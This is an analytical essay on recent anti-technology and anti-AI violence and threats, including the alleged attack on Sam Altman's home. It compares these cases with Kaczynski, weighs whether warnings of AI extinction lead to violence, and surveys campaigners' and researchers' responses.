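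On 7 April, three days before the attack on Altman's home, anarchists in Italy and France used incendiary devices at the site of a university technology centre in Pisa and at electrical facilities around Bourges that supply arms factories. The cells that claimed the two attacks objected to the links between technology, research and war.

The Vulkangruppe has been active since 2011 and has carried out at least 13 attacks, on targets including railways and power lines. In 2024 it stopped production for several days at Tesla's factory outside Berlin, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. The group's campaign is older than the present AI industry, so AI can't be the reason it began. AI has probably given an existing movement new targets and a topical justification.

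It is also unclear whether AI motivated other sabotage in Lubrano's survey. Anarchists disrupted French high-speed trains at the opening of the 2024 Olympics, affecting about 800,000 passengers, and condemned the Games as a testing ground for mass policing. Lubrano thinks this may refer to AI surveillance, but it need not. During the 2025 Cannes Film Festival, arson cut power to about 160,000 homes, and those responsible mentioned local technology factories as well as the festival. The only evidence of motive in such cases is usually an anonymous claim of responsibility. These claims are written to win sympathy, so they may give the reasons the writers expect to be popular.

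### Threats against AI companies' staff

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal in July 2026, described a surge in violent rhetoric and threats. It drew on police and other records from San Francisco, where officers had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Two of their cases show how hard it is to assign a motive. On 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope bearing the name of a senior executive. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. His words could have been a threat, a delusion or a sincere warning. In the same month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly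 threatened online to skin the children of its employees as punishment for an alleged theft. That sounds like a personal grudge against the company, apparently unrelated to extinction or data centres.

Ellis and colleagues compare this surge in threats with a single "serious attempt at harm". Threats frighten people even when nobody means to carry them out, and executives have changed their security arrangements because of them. But a rise in reported threats may come partly from companies reporting more of them, so it is an uncertain guide to how many people are preparing an attack.

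### How many attacks have there been?

Nobody has a reliable count of anti-technology terrorist attacks. Lubrano says no comprehensive database of them exists, because existing databases file them under broader headings such as "left-wing", "anarchist" or "right-wing". He wants researchers to recode the old entries.

His own timeline could support a total of anywhere from one to seven, depending on the definition used. Between November 2025 and April 2026 he describes seven incidents, if the fires around Bourges count as one: Meudon, Berlin, Rome, Indianapolis, Pisa, Bourges and the attack on Altman's home. The Rome case was an arrest for alleged preparation. AI or its data centres were part of the target or the stated reasons in four of the seven. Only in Altman's case did the alleged attacker target an AI company or its head out of fear of what AI itself might do.

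Europol, the EU's police agency, attributes 46 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023 to left-wing and anarchist terrorism, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025, including attacks that failed or that police foiled. These figures don't settle the matter, because they cover many attacks unrelated to technology and leave out people on the far right who attack it, such as the eco-fascists whom Lubrano mentions in connection with attacks on telephone masts.

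Jordyn Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by the research network GNET (Global Network on Extremism and Technology), separates extremists whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one technology such as AI, from those who add hostility to technology to some other cause. By this division, the Rome suspect belongs in the first group and most of the European saboteurs in the second. Opposition to a single building is not an ideology, so the Indianapolis shooting does not fit easily into either group.

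Abrams argues from chosen examples that anti-technology content on social media may lead to violence. The examples can establish that such content exists and that some violent people have shared it, but estimating the risk would also require knowing how many people see the same material and commit no violence. Abrams also cites research that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This evidence is broader, but it doesn't show that the fear causes the support, and very few people who tell a researcher that violence can be justified ever commit any.

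Peaceful opposition to AI is far more common than violence. More than 100,000 people have signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. Anger about data centres has reached state legislatures, and a proposal in New York would stop new permits for three years. The people involved in violent incidents are a tiny fraction of those who object to AI, but they can still do great harm, as Kaczynski did on his own.

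### Terrorism labels and the monitoring of activists

After the attack on Altman's home, the federal prosecutor Craig Missakian said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or to coerce officials. American law defines domestic terrorism but has no general offence of that name, so the label mainly affects how the authorities investigate and what sentence they seek. The alleged document was a call to kill executives and investors, which isn't obviously an attempt to coerce a government.

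Lubrano objects to the wider use of such labels. He notes that a new American counter-terrorism strategy makes far-left terrorism a top priority, and he thinks it would be a mistake to class anti-technology violence as far-left terrorism. Some of the attackers are on the far right and some have little or no ideology, while most anarchist attacks hit property and seldom cause casualties. He also warns against treating lawful critics of technology as extremists, including those who want to dismantle the whole system by peaceful means. An agency that watched people for holding such opinions would be policing belief, and would seem to confirm what the extremists say about surveillance.

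AI companies also monitor threats themselves. The American Prospect reports that Anthropic has used Samdesk, an alert service, to steer an executive away from a possible confrontation and in through a hotel's service entrance. The company also routinely reports threats to police departments around the country. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents the company reported to the police. In another case, The San Francisco Standard found that Anthropic had reported a man to the police over something he had told Claude, its AI model.

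This supports the claim that Anthropic keeps track of particular people, but not the stronger claim that it does so merely because they campaign against AI. Outsiders can't check how the company decides whom to track. A security team may consider a protester "concerning" for shouting at an executive outside a hotel, even if he broke no law, and he would have no obvious way to find out about an entry under his name or to dispute it.

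## Do the recent attacks resemble Kaczynski's, and do warnings about AI lead to violence?

Only one of the recent cases, the one in Rome, has a documented connection with Kaczynski. The attack on Altman's home resembles his campaign in one important way, because the attacker allegedly used violence to draw attention to a written argument. But the two men feared different things. The Indianapolis shooting has little in common with either. The details of the Altman and Rome cases are still allegations, and the only direct evidence of motive in Indianapolis is a note reading "No Data Centers".

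| | Kaczynski | Altman's home | Indianapolis | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | End industrial society | Kill Altman and prompt others to attack AI executives | Apparently to oppose a data centre | End modern technological society |
| Grievance | Loss of freedom and of the power process | Fear of human extinction | A planned data centre | Civilisation as oppression |
| Target | Scientists, technology businesses, universities, airlines | Head of an AI company, then its offices | Councillor who backed the project | Major institutions |
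| Duration | 17 years | One morning | One night | Arrest before any attack |
| Links to others | None | Posts on two campaign groups' open forums | None known | More than 200,000 Instagram followers |
| Debt to Kaczynski | – | None documented | None documented | Alleged inspiration |

Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that if he was going to call on others to kill, he must "lead by example". Lubrano connects this with "propaganda of the deed", the idea that an attack can influence the public by setting an example. Kaczynski also sought attention, and said in paragraph 96 of his manifesto that he had killed to get it. But he concealed his identity with the initials FC and avoided arrest for 17 years, while Moreno-Gama allegedly carried a document with his own name on it. Kaczynski would have objected even to AI that worked perfectly and stayed under human control, whereas Moreno-Gama's reported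 writings are about extinction.

Moreno-Gama's known model was Luigi Mangione. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama made his remark about "Luigi-ing" executives in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. According to RealClearMarkets, he also found it "interesting" that so many people could excuse the killing Mangione is accused of. His online name, "Butlerian Jihadist", came from the novel *Dune*.

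Mangione had read Kaczynski's manifesto and gave it four stars in a Goodreads review in January 2024. He wrote that Kaczynski had maimed innocent people and belonged in prison, but called him an extreme political revolutionary rather than a crazy Luddite. Kaczynski may therefore have influenced Moreno-Gama indirectly, through Mangione, though there is no evidence that Moreno-Gama knew of the review. According to The National, Lubrano told an audience in Washington that an anti-technology extremist who ignores Kaczynski is like a communist who ignores Marx. That comparison fits the Rome suspect better than Moreno-Gama.

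### Three kinds of grievance

In his book *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano divides the grievances behind anti-technology extremism into three kinds. Material grievances concern lost jobs, exploitation and growing inequality. Ontological grievances concern the loss of meaning, identity and control over one's life. Existential grievances concern technology as a threat to humanity, nature or civilisation.

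Kaczynski's main grievance was ontological, since his case rests on the power process, though paragraph 175 of the manifesto also describes workers who can no longer find a job. Moreno-Gama's appears to have been existential, judging from the published evidence. The Rome suspect saw civilisation as oppressive, which puts him close to Kaczynski, and his attachment to nature may add an existential element. The Indianapolis note fits best among material grievances, because residents were protesting about the data centre's effects on their neighbourhood. But the note is only three words long and doesn't show whether the shooter shared the residents' reasons.

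These differences affect what might satisfy each person. A council can cancel a data centre, and governments could in principle stop the development of AI that might cause extinction. Kaczynski would have accepted neither as a solution.

### The accountability gap

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, argues that AI produces a kind of anger that Lubrano's account leaves out. An automated system might, for example, wrongly refuse someone's claim for benefits. The engineers who designed it had never heard of the claimant, the company that sold it didn't handle the claim, and the official who sent the letter didn't make the decision. The claimant is harmed, but no one person chose to harm them, a problem Veilleux-Lepage calls the accountability gap.

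The claimant then looks for someone who can put things right. Appeals may be expensive or impossible, and AI spreads faster than courts and regulators can adapt. Veilleux-Lepage argues that discontented people are more likely to turn to violence when they can name a target. If nobody is clearly responsible, they may direct their anger at a visible symbol of the system, such as a chief executive, a researcher, a councillor or a data centre. If executives hire guards, attackers may target people without them.

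This theoretical framework has not been tested. Veilleux-Lepage built it from historical comparisons and a few early cases, and he doesn't claim to predict attacks. He accepts that hundreds of millions of people live with the conditions he describes, while only a handful have allegedly acted on them. He argues that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. A proper test might take people who suffered similar harms from automated decisions and compare those who had a named official to complain to with those who didn't.

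Neither American case illustrates the gap well. The Indianapolis councillor had publicly backed the data centre, so anyone angry about it knew whom to blame. Moreno-Gama allegedly blamed particular executives for a catastrophe that hadn't happened, and no automated decision is known to have harmed him. Veilleux-Lepage recognises this difference and treats fear of extinction as a separate path to violence. The gap may better explain violence by people who lose work or benefits to automated systems, but no known attacker has fitted that description. The gap isn't unique to AI, since Kaczynski also attacked individuals as representatives of a system that no one person controlled.

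### The dispute over rhetoric

After the attack on Altman's home, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticised the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that when prominent writers keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. She said such talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if it never calls for violence, and she named Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

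The investor Garry Tan went further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. He also described Moreno-Gama as a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. PauseAI denies that he was a member.

But leaders of AI companies have issued similar warnings. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes Elon Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". RealClearMarkets blames "doom rhetoric", but also says Moreno-Gama's writing drew on Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent. If people who issue warnings are to blame when an attacker has read them, the AI industry is partly to blame.

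Veilleux-Lepage objects to a different message from executives, that AI is inevitable and certain to change everything. According to The National, he thinks this message can make vulnerable people desperate. When Altman asked the public to calm the debate, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had inflamed it.

OpenAI staff disagreed in public. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called some criticism of AI "not necessarily responsible", and his colleague Jason Wolfe objected to treating all critics as "doomers". Duffy reports that Wolfe viewed Lehane's comments more favourably after reading them in full.

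Another explanation is that people have lost faith in lawful ways of influencing AI. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) notes that only 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 15 per cent trust AI companies to decide how people develop and use it. She argues that when neither seems to respond to the public, a few people may see violence as the only answer. This is plausible, but trust in American government has been falling for decades, so lost faith can't by itself explain a cluster of attacks in 2026.

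Dee (2026), in *Fighting technology is futile*, doubts that Moreno-Gama was radicalised in the usual sense. She describes his writing as Yudkowsky's without the caveats or the calls for nonviolence, and thinks such ideas are most dangerous to people who already feel hopeless.

### The campaigners' replies

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and describes the group's contact with the suspect. He joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. Dee connects the warning with a post from December 2025 that read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says he held no role and attended no events. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages but stopped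 when the group realised that investigators might need them.

Stop AI says Moreno-Gama joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting when the answer was yes. In a post on X, the group said that it has always been nonviolent, but Duffy notes that it also said it had removed its co-founders in 2025 after they made provocative statements about violence. *You can't trust violence* says that Stop AI counts damage to property as violence, so by the group's standard the attack would be violent even if it were only the "property crime" that Moreno-Gama's lawyer describes.

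Both groups argue that peaceful campaigning makes violence less likely. PauseAI says that without organised movements, isolated and desperate people would have nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters "to give people something other than violence to do". The groups' claim is as untested as Weiss-Blatt's. Moreno-Gama had access to such communities and allegedly attacked anyway, but nobody can count the people these communities may have talked out of violence.

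The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, also condemned the attack. Its head, Anthony Aguirre, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) responds that leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave peacefully, but can't guarantee that every unstable person will listen. He thinks it would be foolish to stop discussing a danger to everyone because somebody might react violently.

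Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, agrees but asks some campaigners to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He still thinks that people who believe superintelligence will kill everyone should say so. Calling someone a mass murderer suggests that this person deserves punishment, whereas a prediction leaves open what people should do about it.

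### What would show that warnings cause violence?

To show that warnings of extinction lead to violence, researchers would need to find that people who encountered them were more likely to plan or commit violence than similar people who did not. They would also have to rule out that people already inclined to violence seek out frightening material. Researchers could show apocalyptic warnings to some volunteers and sober ones to others, then measure their approval of violence. But approval of violence is a poor predictor of committing it, and attacks are so rare that studying them directly may be impossible.

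Knowing what one attacker read is no substitute for such a comparison. Moreno-Gama recommended Yudkowsky's book to his Instagram followers, and RealClearMarkets says he became what he called a "crusader" after reading critics of AI. These writers probably shaped his fears, but that doesn't show that he would have been peaceful without them, or explain why other readers of the same book attacked nobody. His lawyers' claim that he was psychotic further weakens the inference that his reading led him to violence.

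Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times, so belief in a coming catastrophe is not enough to make people violent. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. But the dead included a landlord and a border patrol agent, so the case is poor evidence that fear of AI leads people to attack those who build it.

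### From extinction risk to violence

Some opponents of AI regulation say that people worried about extinction can't be sincere when they condemn violence, because anyone who really believed that AI would kill everyone would attack the people building it. Mowshowitz collects several examples of this argument and points out that it leaves campaigners no acceptable position, since those who support violence are dangerous and those who reject it are accused of not believing their own warning.

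The belief that AI may kill everyone doesn't by itself justify violence. A person would also have to believe that an attack would reduce the risk, that no lawful way of reducing it remained, and that the attack's benefits would outweigh the harm from the backlash. Mowshowitz also thinks violence would be immoral even if it worked.

Yudkowsky denies that an attack would reduce the risk. He says that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it down, the company would replace him. If one AI company failed, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. A ban would have to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in all the others. Moen raised a similar difficulty about Kaczynski's revolution, which would also have to succeed worldwide.

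Yudkowsky compares violence against AI developers to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. A commenter on his essay objects that the comparison misses how an attacker probably thinks. Altman does have some influence on AI development, so an attacker might hope to gain time or frighten others into slowing down.

Attacks on technology have sometimes delayed it. English farm workers who broke threshing machines in 1830 slowed the machines' spread in the affected counties. A local delay could protect a farm worker's winter job, but delaying one AI company achieves little while its rivals continue. Yudkowsky concedes that closing part of the industry might postpone extinction slightly. An attack might therefore have a small benefit, but the harm from a backlash could easily outweigh it.

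He also thinks there is still a lawful way to restrain AI. He wants a treaty that would put the specialised chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. As a precedent, he cites the effort to limit nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility. Abrams says fourteen American states are considering moratoriums on data centres, which would not stop AI worldwide but do show that legislators respond to public pressure.

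These measures may seem too slow to someone who expects superintelligence very soon, but violence would not solve that problem, because governments would still have to negotiate the ban afterwards. Moreno-Gama himself reportedly told an interviewer that "we need to exhaust all our peaceful means" before considering violence, and by April 2026 nobody had come close to doing so.

The likely backlash is harder to judge. Yudkowsky says nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often, particularly in states with functioning police, and that violent ones lose the sympathy of politicians and the public. One commenter who reviewed studies of protests was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work, but much less sure that they backfire. Another suspected researchers are reluctant to publish findings favourable to violence. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that a radical fringe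 can give a movement's moderates more credibility, and that the movement was gaining visibility even as people criticised the fringe.

McAdam's point is serious, but a treaty requires more than greater visibility. Legislators would have to vote for a pause, rival governments would have to trust one another enough to accept inspections, and states would have to enforce the rules for years. Joy's plan for relinquishment depended on similar cooperation. Attacks make it easier for governments to treat campaigners as a security threat and harder for politicians to support their proposals. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* also points out that campaigners can compete with companies and states in research and argument but would be hopelessly outmatched in a physical conflict.

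Critics reply that Yudkowsky supports force too. In 2023 he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike if it defied an international ban. He distinguishes this from private violence because a government can announce the rule in advance, apply it everywhere and let people avoid the force by obeying. A commenter objects that real states are often capricious. That is a reason to worry about how governments would enforce a ban, but it doesn't make an arson attack more likely to bring one about.

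### Proposed responses

Lubrano recommends better threat assessment, more security for companies' leaders and staff, and spare capacity in power and communications networks so that one act of sabotage can't disable them. These measures could prevent harm whatever the attackers' motives. But if Veilleux-Lepage is right that attackers turn to easier targets, protecting only executives would leave researchers and local officials more exposed.

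Abrams, like Lubrano, thinks the authorities should distinguish lawful protest from extremism. She says intelligence agencies should look for signs of violent intent without expanding surveillance of people who oppose AI. Lubrano told Goldman that governments and companies should engage with groups that oppose AI, and recalled that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machinery. Talking to critics may not stop a lone attacker, but it could weaken the claim that lawful protest is useless.

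Regulation could also address the grievances. Veilleux-Lepage supports New York's moratorium on data centres because it would give officials time to study the centres' effects on water and the environment and publish the findings. He thinks this would narrow the accountability gap. Rules that named who was responsible for an automated decision and let people appeal it would address that gap more directly.

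Some technology executives object that regulation after an attack is a concession to extremists. Veilleux-Lepage replies that "Regulation isn't necessarily like concession to grievance". The objection has some force when a government changes policy only out of fear, since that could encourage more attacks. But many people wanted limits on data centres and advanced AI before April 2026, for reasons that did not depend on the violence. If legislators rejected a sound rule merely because an attacker also wanted it, an attacker could block any reform by endorsing it.
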